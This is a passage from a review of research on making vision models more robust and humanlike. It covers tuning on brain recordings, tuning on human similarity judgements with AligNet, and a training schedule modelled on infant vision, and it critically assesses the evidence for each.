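Higher learning rates and longer training didn't produce a larger effect. The group tried 18 combinations of the two, and the best average gain was still 0.006. With the highest learning rate and the longest training, alignment fell by 0.058.

Vision transformers generally gained more than convolutional networks. ResNet-50 and ConvNeXt-S, a more recent convolutional design, improved very little and sometimes became less brain-like. Gokce and colleagues suggest that transformers adapt more easily because their architecture has fewer built-in assumptions. This result is encouraging for web-scale models, most of which are transformers, but the networks tuned here had been pretrained only on ImageNet. Model size had no consistent effect. From smallest to largest, the average gain was 0.006 for ViT-S, 0.004 for ViT-B and 0.007 for ViT-L.

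Gokce and colleagues found that recordings from later visual areas raised alignment more than those from early ones. Shao and colleagues had found the same order for robustness, but they used every area to guide the same late layer, so V1 may have done worse because it fits that layer poorly. Gokce and colleagues avoided this problem by attaching each area's loss to the layer that best matched it. However, they acknowledge that later layers can partly undo a change made in an early one, so their experiment may also understate the benefit of early areas.

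### Why better alignment is not evidence of robustness

Gokce and colleagues did not test any of their brain-tuned networks on corrupted images, natural distribution shift or adversarial attacks, so their results provide no evidence that neural fine-tuning makes a transformer more robust. The networks' higher alignment scores do not imply robustness either, because in the VOneNet experiments, models that predicted V1 equally well differed widely in robustness.

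One experiment in their appendix does link alignment with robustness, but it measured how training for robustness affects alignment. Ten epochs of adversarial fine-tuning raised the mean alignment of a ResNet-152 from 0.523 to 0.539. That is more than twice the gain ViT-S made from brain recordings, and it required no brain data. The two networks differ in architecture and size, so the comparison is rough. The experiment shows that training for robustness can make a network more brain-like, but this doesn't imply that training a network to be more brain-like makes it more robust.

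The missing test would take little work, since the group has released its code. It would compare four versions of the same transformer: the original, one tuned on brain recordings, one tuned on shuffled recordings, and one given the same amount of extra ImageNet training. The last version matters because each reported gain is relative to the untouched original, which had no extra training. Even if the alignment gain is tiny, the robustness gain may not be, because the two need not be proportional.

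Convolutional networks have been tested for robustness, both in the earlier work by Dapello and colleagues on macaque IT and in Djambazovska's (2023) master's thesis, *Bridging Artificial and Primate Vision*. Djambazovska trained a convolutional network to match macaque IT recordings and reported greater robustness to image perturbations and adversarial attacks. The finding supports the hypothesis, but it may not hold for transformers, because the two architectures responded so differently to neural fine-tuning.

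### Tuning CLIP on judgements and MEG

In *Shifting Attention to You*, Zhao, Hu and colleagues (2025) tuned one version of a large web-scale CLIP vision transformer on human behaviour and another on MEG recordings, so the two signals can be compared in the same model.

The behavioural data came from an odd-one-out task, in which people see three objects and choose the one that fits least well with the others. Earlier researchers had summarised a large set of these choices as 66 dimensions, such as "metallic", "fluffy" and "wood-related", and given every object a score on each. Zhao and colleagues fed the names of the dimensions to CLIP's text network and a picture to its image network. The picture's similarity to each name was its predicted score on that dimension, and training reduced the squared difference between the predicted and human-derived scores.

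On 48 objects excluded from training, the correlation between the model's similarities and people's rose from 0.32 to 0.78. Part of this increase may come from the measurement, because the group scored the original CLIP on its 768 general-purpose image features and the tuned model on the 66 dimensions designed to describe these judgements. The comparison is fairer on a separate benchmark of image similarity, where the group used the same kind of features for both models. Agreement with people on that benchmark rose from 81% to 88% with the 768 features and from 79% to 84% with the 66 dimensions.

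That is a real improvement, but it may not require human judgements, since adversarial fine-tuning produced a similar gain in the comparable test by Croce and colleagues.

The MEG version learned to reproduce how the similarities between people's brain responses to different pictures change over time. It weighted CLIP's layers differently at different times after a picture appeared. Its correlation with the human similarity judgements peaked at 0.65, at around 600 milliseconds, which is well above the original CLIP but below the version trained on behaviour. The 0.65 isn't due to brain data alone, because the MEG version kept the text network from the behavioural training.

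Zhao and colleagues describe their models as robust, meaning that the gains carried over to other participants and other sets of pictures. Their tests included blurred pictures, but they measured how well the model predicted brain activity, not whether it could still name the objects. The MEG version improved less on degraded pictures than on clear ones, probably because it had trained only on clear ones. Neural fine-tuning on clean photographs may therefore not give a model the brain's tolerance of poor images.

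### Small updates to very large models

Adjusting every weight becomes expensive as models grow, and a few thousand brain responses are little data for billions of weights. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, avoids both problems by leaving each original weight matrix W unchanged and learning a small correction:

W′ = W + B · A

If W is 1,000 by 1,000, it contains a million numbers. With a rank of 16, B is 1,000 by 16 and A is 16 by 1,000, so training adjusts only 32,000 numbers. Gokce and colleagues found that LoRA raised ViT-S's alignment by an average of 0.004, compared with 0.006 for full fine-tuning. Most of that difference came from one noisy EEG dataset.

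In *Scaling Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning for Brain Encoding*, Ying, Sun and colleagues (2026) applied LoRA to nine multimodal models with 4.7 to 104 billion parameters. They used fMRI recordings of four people watching the television series *Friends*, and trained each model to predict the brain responses from the video, sound and transcript. LoRA improved the predictions of all nine models. The table gives the correlation between predicted and measured activity for Qwen3-Omni, the model they studied most closely.

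| What the brain data trained | Trained parameters | Unseen season of *Friends* | Other films |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear readout only | 52 million | 0.287 | 0.187 |
| Readout and all weights used | 20.3 billion | 0.320 | 0.217 |
| Readout and LoRA | 61 million | 0.322 | 0.222 |

LoRA trained about 0.3% as many parameters as full fine-tuning, yet matched it on the unseen season and did slightly better on other films. When the group refitted only the readout for a person whose recordings had not been used to train the correction, the model kept 97% of the usual improvement.

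This removes one practical excuse for not testing large models, because brain recordings are plentiful enough to change a model of this size in a way that generalizes to new people and films. But the model was trained only to predict brain activity, with no classification loss to preserve its other abilities. Ying and colleagues call the results on other films "out-of-distribution", a term that often refers to robust classification. Here it refers to predicting fMRI responses to unfamiliar films, so the results don't show whether the tuned model would recognize a sketch or resist an attack.

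That test should include shuffled recordings. Ying and colleagues cite a 2025 finding that shuffled targets sometimes reproduce much of the benefit attributed to brain-based losses, and the same thing happened in some of the early experiments on small networks.

### Learning from judgements instead of neurons

Harmonization, which Fel and colleagues introduced in 2022, is one of several ways to guide a network with human behaviour. It uses people's ClickMe maps to influence which parts of an image the network relies on.

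AligNet instead influences which images a network treats as similar. Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2024) developed the method at Google DeepMind and described it in *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels*, which *Nature* published in November 2025. They argue that vision models represent fine distinctions, such as those between breeds of dog, better than broad ones. An ordinary ViT-B classifier, for instance, placed pictures of lizards close to some plants and fruits with similar colours, textures or backgrounds, whereas people group lizards with other animals.

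The method again relies on the odd-one-out task, but there are far too many possible questions to ask people. THINGS, the image collection behind the human data, covers 1,854 kinds of object, which already gives more than a billion combinations of three. The group therefore trained a model to answer in people's place:

1. Take SigLIP, a web-scale image–text model similar to CLIP, and learn a simple transformation of its features so that they reproduce people's choices, including how uncertain people are. This is the teacher.
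2. Use the teacher's features to sort ImageNet photographs into clusters, and draw sets of three in which two photographs tend to be more closely related than the third.
3. Let the teacher estimate how people would choose in each set.
4. Fine-tune another pretrained model, the student, to give the same estimates.

In a simplified form, a model's similarities between the three pictures become probabilities:

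p_ij = exp(s_ij) / [exp(s_12) + exp(s_13) + exp(s_23)]

where s_ij is the similarity of pictures i and j, and p_ij is the probability that they form the closest pair, which makes the remaining picture the odd one out. The student learns by reducing the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the teacher's probabilities p to its own probabilities q:

L = Σ p_ij · log(p_ij / q_ij)

This loss is zero when the two sets of probabilities are identical. Suppose, for example, that the teacher's similarities are 3 for a dog and a wolf, 1 for the dog and a trout, and 0 for the wolf and the trout. The teacher's probabilities for the three pairs are then 84%, 11% and 4%. If a student gives the dog and the wolf 99%, it chooses the same pair as the teacher, but training still moves it toward 84%, which carries information about how clear the choice would be to people.

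On new questions from the human dataset, the teacher matched people's choices 61.7% of the time. Guessing would give 33.3%, and disagreement among people limits any model to about 66.7%. The teacher's answers are therefore a good substitute for human ones, though they include any mistakes that SigLIP makes outside the range of the human data.

### Behavioural gains and their limits

Muttenthaler and colleagues tuned student models that had been trained in different ways, including ordinary classifiers, DINOv2, a captioning model called CapPa, and a smaller SigLIP. They then collected new human judgements of three kinds. The table shows the range across models in how often they agreed with the majority of people.

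| Type of question | Before AligNet | After AligNet | Human benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three broadly different categories | 36.1–57.4% | 65.7–68.6% | 61.9% |
| Three pictures from one category | 46.0–62.9% | 58.9–62.9% | 65.9% |
| Two from one category, one from another | 70.4–93.7% | up to 93.2% | 89.2% |

A tuned model can exceed the human benchmark because the majority's answer is less noisy than one person's. The largest gains came on broad distinctions, where the ordinary ViT-B classifier had scored barely above chance. AligNet raised ViT-B's score on these questions by about 30 points. It raised DINOv2's by 11 points from 57.4%, the highest score before tuning. Better pretraining had therefore reduced the benefit of human judgements without removing it. Supporters of biological priors hope to see the same pattern for robustness.

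AligNet also made the models' uncertainty more humanlike. For broad distinctions, the correlation between a model's uncertainty and the time people took to answer rose from at most 0.18 to about 0.5. If the same holds for the classification decisions users care about, this could help them anticipate which ones a model will be uncertain about.

Neither scale nor realistic training images brought models as close to human judgements as tuning did. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a large multimodal model from 2025, agreed with people less often than the tuned vision models, and about as often as the better untuned ones or slightly more often. Models trained on EcoSet's everyday photographs did poorly.

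### Does AligNet make models more robust?

The group tested the tuned features by keeping them fixed and training a linear classifier on top. With one labelled example per class, the tuned models did better than the untuned ones in 32 of 40 combinations of model and dataset. DINOv2's accuracy on pet breeds increased 2.7-fold. Tuning brought no improvement in the other eight, so it can't be relied on to help in every use.

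BREEDS tests natural distribution shift by drawing the training and test images of a class from different subgroups. For example, a classifier might learn "dog" from some breeds and be tested on others. AligNet improved every model on all four BREEDS benchmarks, and the ordinary ViT-B classifier gained most. It also raised every model's accuracy on ImageNet-A, by up to 9.5 percentage points. Muttenthaler and colleagues consider this improvement comparable to those from methods designed specifically for robustness.

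AligNet's results are the most direct evidence that tuning large pretrained models with human data improves robustness. But both tests make the method look somewhat better than it is. A model does well on BREEDS by placing unfamiliar breeds near familiar ones, which is very close to what AligNet teaches. The BREEDS images also come from ImageNet, the source of the AligNet training sets, so the tuning may already have moved the test breeds closer to the training breeds. A gain of 9.5 points on ImageNet-A could reflect little more than a slightly better classifier, given the steep trend that Taori and colleagues found. Comparing each model's change on ImageNet-A with its change on ordinary ImageNet would settle this.

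The effect of the human judgements is also hard to separate from the effect of the teacher that supplies them. SigLIP is a strong web-scale model, and a weaker student may benefit from imitating it even without human judgements. The large gain for the ViT-B classifier would also be expected from ordinary distillation. The right control is a student that learns from the same SigLIP model without the transformation that fits it to people's choices. If that student improved just as much on BREEDS and ImageNet-A, the human judgements would explain the humanlike choices but not the robustness.

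Neither BREEDS nor ImageNet-A contains computed attacks, which remain the largest weakness of web-scale models. There is little reason to expect AligNet to remove this weakness, because its loss compares different clean photographs. Unlike FARE's loss, it does not require a photograph and its attacked copy to have similar features.

### Comparing the two signals

Human judgements are much easier to collect than brain recordings. For the Natural Scenes Dataset, eight people each spent 30 to 40 sessions in a scanner, viewing at least about 9,000 images. The largest macaque dataset that Gokce and colleagues used required implanted electrodes. People can answer an odd-one-out question with a single choice and no special equipment. Zhao and colleagues report that behavioural tuning worked with as few as 100 images.

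A single choice also contains far less information than a brain scan. Picking one of three pictures provides at most log₂ 3, or about 1.6, bits, while one scan measures thousands of points. Judgements become cheap at scale mainly because a teacher model can extrapolate from them. Models can also extrapolate from recordings of neurons, as the early experiments with predicted responses showed. The difference in cost is therefore greatest when researchers collect the original data, and smaller once they have a good model of it.

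The results of Gokce and colleagues only partly support the common view that noise explains the small effects of neural data. The noise ceiling in the table measures how repeatable the test responses are, where 1 means perfectly repeatable. The last column shows how much tuning ViT-S on each dataset raised its average alignment.

| Recordings used for tuning | Noise ceiling | Gain in alignment |
|---|---|---|
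| Macaque electrodes | 0.98 | 0.005 |
| fMRI, Natural Scenes Dataset | 0.55 | 0.007 |
| fMRI, THINGS | 0.51 | 0.009 |
| EEG, second THINGS dataset | 0.49 | 0.005 |
| MEG, THINGS | 0.35 | 0.010 |
| EEG, first THINGS dataset | 0.30 | 0.001 |

The noisiest recordings did worst, but the cleanest produced only half the gain that MEG did. The datasets also differ in species, number of subjects and brain coverage, any of which could matter more than noise. Human choices are not especially clean either, because people disagree enough on the odd-one-out task that even a perfect model would score only about 67%. Some of that disagreement is useful because it shows which distinctions are unclear, and AligNet trains on it.

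So far, the proven effects favour tuning on human judgements over tuning on brain recordings. AligNet improved accuracy under natural shift and usually helped when labelled data was scarce, while neural fine-tuning made transformers slightly more brain-like and slightly less accurate. The results differ partly because the two groups measured different things. To compare the signals fairly, researchers could tune the same DINOv2 model for the same number of steps on fMRI, on judgements, on shuffled versions of both, and with FARE, then test every model on the same corruptions, shifts and attacks.

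### Is a human judgement a biological prior?

Human choices come from a biological organism, but so do ImageNet's labels and many of the captions that CLIP learned from. If every human response counted as a biological prior, CLIP would already have many such priors, and the contrast between biology and scale would disappear.

It is reasonable to treat similarity judgements differently from labels, because thousands of odd-one-out choices reveal how people's minds arrange objects relative to one another, while a label records only an object's accepted name. Cognitive scientists collected the judgements to study that arrangement. The version of CLIP that Zhao and colleagues tuned only on behavioural data also predicted MEG recordings better than the original CLIP, so the judgements seem to capture something about the brain.

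Similarity judgements do not constrain how a network processes an image. A model could reproduce every choice using mechanisms that no brain has, and the choices reflect language and culture as well as vision. It is more useful to treat AligNet as a form of human supervision that competes with neural data. On that reading, its gains are not evidence that the biology of vision still helps web-scale models. AligNet has produced a measured improvement in the robustness of a large pretrained transformer, which brain recordings have yet to do, and its signal is easier to collect.

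## Training on a schedule modelled on infant vision

Unlike methods that train a network to match brain recordings or human judgements, a developmental schedule changes only the training images, which start as poor as a newborn's sight and gradually improve. Lu and colleagues took this idea furthest with their developmental visual diet (DVD), posted in July 2025 and later published in *Nature Machine Intelligence*. Their small networks relied much more on shape than ordinary ones did, and were more robust to damaged images and weak attacks. Lu and colleagues also claim that these networks outperform foundation models, which are large general-purpose models trained on far more data. That claim rests on two tests of shape recognition, and nobody seems to have tried the schedule on a web-scale model.

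### Earlier training from blurry to sharp

Some researchers think poor early sight helps babies. A baby who can't see fine detail has to recognize things by their overall form, and may keep doing so once their sight improves. Lu and colleagues cite children born with cataracts, who can have lasting trouble recognizing how features are arranged even after surgery. This is weak support, because these children may have missed most early vision, both blurry and sharp.

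Experiments on networks give more direct evidence. An MIT article, *Babies' poor vision may help organize visual brain pathways*, describes two from one laboratory. In one, networks trained on grey images before colour ones recognized objects more robustly than networks trained only on colour. In the other, networks trained on blurry images before sharp ones also did better. *Potential role of developmental experience in the emergence of the parvo-magno distinction* (Vogelsang, Vogelsang and colleagues, 2025) reports that training networks on images in a developmental order made them process shape more globally, as people do.

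However, Jang and Tong found in 2021 that networks trained on blurry and then clear faces stayed robust to blur, but networks trained the same way on objects did not. According to Lu and colleagues, earlier work of this kind usually simulated only acuity, with one or a few fixed levels of blur, and the networks still showed far less shape bias than humans do.

### How the schedule changes an image

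Lu and colleagues gathered decades of published measurements of human sight from birth to age 25. They fitted a smooth curve to each of three abilities: acuity (the finest visible detail), contrast sensitivity (the faintest visible difference in brightness) and colour sensitivity. Each curve gives a value for any age t in months, and these values determine how the method alters each training image.

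Eye charts express acuity as a Snellen fraction. A person with 20/600 vision has to stand 20 feet away to see what someone with normal sight can see from 600. For an image w pixels wide and a Snellen fraction x, the method applies a Gaussian blur of width

σ = 4 · (20/600) · w / (100 · x)

For contrast, a Fourier transform splits the image into waves of different spatial frequencies. The method deletes every wave whose power is below

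T_t = P_max · β · (1 − C_t) / max(t/λ, 1)

where P_max is the power of the strongest wave and C_t is contrast sensitivity on a scale from 0 to 1. The constant β sets the threshold at birth, and λ controls how quickly it falls. For colour, the method mixes the image with a grey copy of itself:

I_t = (1 − S_t) · I_grey + S_t · I_colour

where S_t rises from 0 in a newborn to 1 in an adult.

The example uses a 224-pixel-wide photograph of a large red ball, with β = 0.0001 and λ = 150. The newborn column assumes 20/600 vision and no contrast or colour sensitivity. The four-year-old's abilities are invented round numbers, not points on the published curves.

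| | Newborn | Four years old |
|---|---|---|
| Acuity | 20/600 | 20/40 |
| Width of the blur, σ | 9.0 pixels | 0.6 pixels |
| Contrast sensitivity, C_t | 0 | 0.5 |
| Weakest wave kept, as a share of the strongest wave's power | 0.01% | 0.005% |
| Colour sensitivity, S_t | 0 | 0.6 |
| Red, green and blue values of the ball, originally 200, 50, 50 | 95, 95, 95 | 158, 68, 68 |

For the newborn, the blur spreads the ball's edge over about a tenth of the picture's width, and the ball becomes a grey disc. Any small pattern printed on it disappears. At four, the edge is nearly sharp and the ball is a dull red, but the faintest details are still missing.

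All tests use sharp, full-colour images, so the trained network runs as fast as an ordinary one, and no filter weakens an attack before it reaches the trained layers.

### Shape bias and its price

The main experiments trained ResNet-50 networks for 300 epochs on ImageNet, EcoSet, or a smaller version of EcoSet with 280,000 photographs. The ordinary networks had the same training settings and standard augmentations, which already included some blur, greyscale and brightness changes.

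The human measurements don't determine how many months a network should age per epoch, or the values of β and λ, so Lu and colleagues tried 48 combinations on a smaller version of EcoSet and picked three. DVD-P favours accuracy, DVD-S favours shape, and DVD-B is a compromise between the two. The table gives the results after training on the full EcoSet.

| Network | Months of age per epoch | Epochs until age 25 | Shape bias |
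|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ResNet-50 | – | – | 34% |
| DVD-P | 4 | 75 | 70% |
| DVD-B | 2 | 150 | 83% |
| DVD-S | 1 | 300 | 90% |

Adults follow shape in about 96% of decisions and children aged four to six in about 88%, so only DVD-S reached the human range. DVD-P doubled the ordinary network's shape bias and also raised accuracy on clean images from 63.0% to 65.0%. DVD-B increased shape bias further but was 4.3 points less accurate than the ordinary network. Infobae's *Un modelo de IA inspirado en el desarrollo infantil* (2026), a news report, presents the method as not reducing accuracy, which is true only of DVD-P.

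These scores may be slightly inflated. Lu and colleagues chose the three versions partly by their shape bias, then reported shape bias as a main result. They also took the median over 16 categories, which hides a few categories where a network does badly. Neither problem could explain a rise from 34% to 90%, but both matter when the margin over another model is only a few points.

The schedule also raised shape bias in eight other networks, including the transformers ViT-B and DeiT-B, and in self-supervised training. Because it doesn't change the architecture, it avoids the problem that kept V1 front ends out of transformers. But Lu and colleagues report only shape bias for these networks. The corruption and attack results below all come from ResNet-50.

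DVD-B already had a strong shape bias at a simulated age of 20 months, and Lu and colleagues point out that toddlers have one by about two years. But children and networks are tested quite differently. *A Developmentally-Inspired Examination of Shape versus Texture Bias in Machines* (2022) explains that a child hears a made-up name for an object and decides whether the name also fits an object with the same shape or one with the same texture. A network classifies a single image, such as a cat with an elephant's skin.

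### Shapes hidden in scenes

A network can score well on shape bias without recognizing whole shapes, so Lu and colleagues used IllusionBench, a set of 6,874 pictures in which the parts of a scene form the outline of something else. For example, the buildings of a medieval village might form a cat. Shape recall is the share of pictures for which the model names the hidden shape.

| Model | Shape recall |
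|---|---|
| Ordinary ResNet-50 | 8.7% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 12.5% |
| ResNet-50 trained on images with altered textures | 14.3% |
| GPT-4o | 15.2% |
| CLIP, ViT with 32-pixel patches | 15.5% |
| DVD-P | 16.4% |
| CLIP, ResNet-50 | 16.7% |
| ViT-L | 17.1% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 21.2% |
| DVD-S | 36.2% |

DVD-S clearly did best, but it still missed nearly two thirds of the hidden shapes, which people recognize easily. DVD-P, the version that keeps its accuracy, did no better than CLIP. Training on altered textures is known to produce high shape bias, but it did little to help a network recognize hidden shapes, so DVD-S seems to have learned something more general.

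### Corruptions and attacks

Lu and colleagues tested DVD-B on 16 kinds of image damage, each at five strengths. At high strengths, it was about twice as accurate as the ordinary network on noise, blur and weather, and three to four times as accurate on other losses of quality, such as missing pixels. Such ratios can exaggerate a gain when accuracy starts low. As blur increased, DVD-B's accuracy on objects and faces fell about as slowly as people's did.

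The blur results are the least surprising, since DVD-B trained on blurry images. The gain on noise is more impressive because the schedule never adds noise. Lu and colleagues did not compare the schedule with PRIME, which removed most of EVNet's gain on corruptions, or with any other augmentation method designed for corruptions. They did compare it with adversarial training, but that is a weak baseline here because it often makes networks worse on corruptions.

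The schedule greatly improved accuracy under attack when the attack budget was very small. The table shows accuracy at the strongest setting of each attack. FGM is a version of FGSM that limits the total size of the change to the image.

| Attack | Ordinary ResNet-50 | DVD-B |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 17% | 40% |
| FGM | 13% | 32% |
| Projected gradient descent | 11% | 39% |

The strongest FGSM and projected gradient descent attacks used an L∞ budget of 0.001, which shifts each value by about a quarter of one brightness level. EVNet also did well at almost exactly this budget but had lost nearly all its accuracy at 4/255, a budget sixteen times larger, and DVD-B may well do the same. DVD-B has no random noise or all-or-nothing steps that could hide its gradients, so its gain at small budgets is probably real. Lu and colleagues also report results for "black-box attacks", but these are random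 noise that isn't tailored to a particular network, so the results belong with corruptions.

Adversarially trained networks did well against the computed attacks but did worse than DVD-B on random noise. They also took 4.6 times as long to train as DVD-B. The schedule is therefore attractive when computing power is limited, but it doesn't replace adversarial training against a serious attacker.

### Contrast, duration and order

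To find out which ability mattered most, Lu and colleagues retrained DVD-B with only some abilities starting out poor.

| Abilities that start out poor | Shape bias |
|---|---|
| None | 34% |
| Acuity | 41% |
| Acuity and colour | 44% |
| Contrast | 73% |
| All three | 85% |

Contrast mattered most by far, which is surprising given the earlier focus on blur. It also gave the most protection against corruptions and attacks, while acuity and colour helped mainly with JPEG compression and some kinds of blur. Lu and colleagues explain that deleting the weak waves leaves an object's shape because those waves carry mostly texture, while the strong ones carry its overall structure.

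Contrast sensitivity matures more slowly than acuity, so the network trained for longer with poor contrast than with strong blur, which could explain part of the difference in effect. Keeping both limits in place for the same number of epochs would be a fairer test of blur. The contrast threshold also removes much of the fine detail that blur would remove, because fine detail in photographs usually has little power.

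There is good evidence that the order of the images affects shape bias, but it is less clear that order matters for robustness to corruptions and attacks. In one control, Lu and colleagues shuffled the levels of acuity, contrast and colour in time, so that the network trained on the same mixture of degraded images but not in developmental order. The chronological version had a clearly higher shape bias after the first 20 simulated months, averaged over three runs. This comparison covers only choices between shape and texture, so the gains on corruptions and attacks could still come from training on degraded images in any order.

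Of the three versions, DVD-S, which trains on immature vision for longest, was the most robust in most tests, and DVD-P was the least. But Huber, Geirhos and Wichmann (2023), in *The developmental trajectory of object recognition robustness*, tested 146 children and nine adults and found that human robustness is essentially complete by age five. If networks keep benefiting from degraded images long after that simulated age, the schedule may be working partly as ordinary augmentation. This is only a suspicion, because the versions also differ in their contrast settings.

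The exact human curves may not matter much. Lu and colleagues got similar results with a gradual contrast threshold and with a more realistic model that has a separate sensitivity for each spatial frequency. That makes the finding more reliable, but a schedule with no basis in human data might work too, and they did not test one. They also warn against treating DVD as an exact picture of what infants see.

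### The comparison with foundation models

The claim that DVD outperforms much larger models covers shape bias and hidden shapes. On corruptions and attacks, Lu and colleagues compared DVD with ordinary and adversarially trained networks, but not with foundation models. ap Verlag's *Kleine KI-Modelle sehen robuster*, a German article about the study, overstates the results in reporting that the small models beat large current systems in several central areas of visual robustness.

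ViT-22B's shape bias of 87% is higher than that of DVD-P or DVD-B and only three points below that of DVD-S trained on EcoSet. Still, the DVD result comes from a ResNet-50, which has far fewer parameters than ViT-22B's 22 billion.

The hidden-shape test put the large multimodal models at a disadvantage. Lu and colleagues write that they explicitly prompted these models to spot the shape, but the prompt in their methods section doesn't mention shapes. It is an instruction to act as an ImageNet classifier and choose one of 1,000 class names. For a picture of a medieval village in the form of a cat, "castle" is a sensible answer but counts as a failure. DVD-S had trained on these same 1,000 classes. The test therefore measures both whether a model can see the shape and which of two correct descriptions it gives. A fairer version would have every model choose among the 16 possible shapes.

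GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 4 Scout are also no longer current. The comparison with CLIP and ViT-L is more convincing because it involved no such prompt, and DVD-S found more than twice as many shapes as either. Networks in general still have difficulty recognizing outlines. In September 2026, Deutschlandfunk's *Menschen sind noch deutlich besser in Bilderkennung als KI-Programme* reported on a study in which more than 200 networks all did worse than people at recognizing silhouettes.

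### Related tests and the missing web-scale experiment

By October 2026, no other group appears to have published a direct replication of DVD. In the nearest independent test, *Learning to See Through a Baby's Eyes*, Cai, Lin and colleagues (2026) trained self-supervised networks with three schedules, one from grey to colour, one from blurry to sharp, and one that kept images in their natural order in time. Each schedule lowered error on corrupted images, in transformers as well as ResNets. This supports the idea that schedules modelled on infant vision improve robustness, and extends it to transformers, whose robustness Lu and colleagues did not report. Cai, Lin and colleagues did not test the contrast schedule, the part of DVD that mattered most.

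Cai and colleagues also object that training with labels is unlike an infant's experience. This objection applies less to DVD's effect on shape bias, which also appeared in self-supervised training.

Pandey, Wood and Wood (2025), in *Computational origins of shape perception*, offer a different explanation for shape perception. They trained transformers on the visual experience of agents moving through a world, and the networks shifted from relying on colour to relying on shape. Using controlled experiments, they traced the change to seeing the same object from many viewpoints. Both explanations could be right, but if varied viewpoints are enough, video might provide much of the benefit without a schedule of degraded images.

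DVD's largest training set, EcoSet, has only 1.5 million images. Fine-tuning DINOv3 on the schedule would not properly test it, because the model has already learned from sharp images. The schedule has to be used from the start of pretraining. It adds little to the cost of a run, so for a developer already planning to pretrain a model, the main extra cost would be a second run for comparison.

DVD's shuffled control gives a hint of what such an experiment might find, because it somewhat resembles web-scale training, which already includes many degraded images in no particular order. If the benefit depends on the order, as it seems to for shape bias, more web data would not provide it. But if degraded images help in any order, a web-scale model already has much of the benefit.
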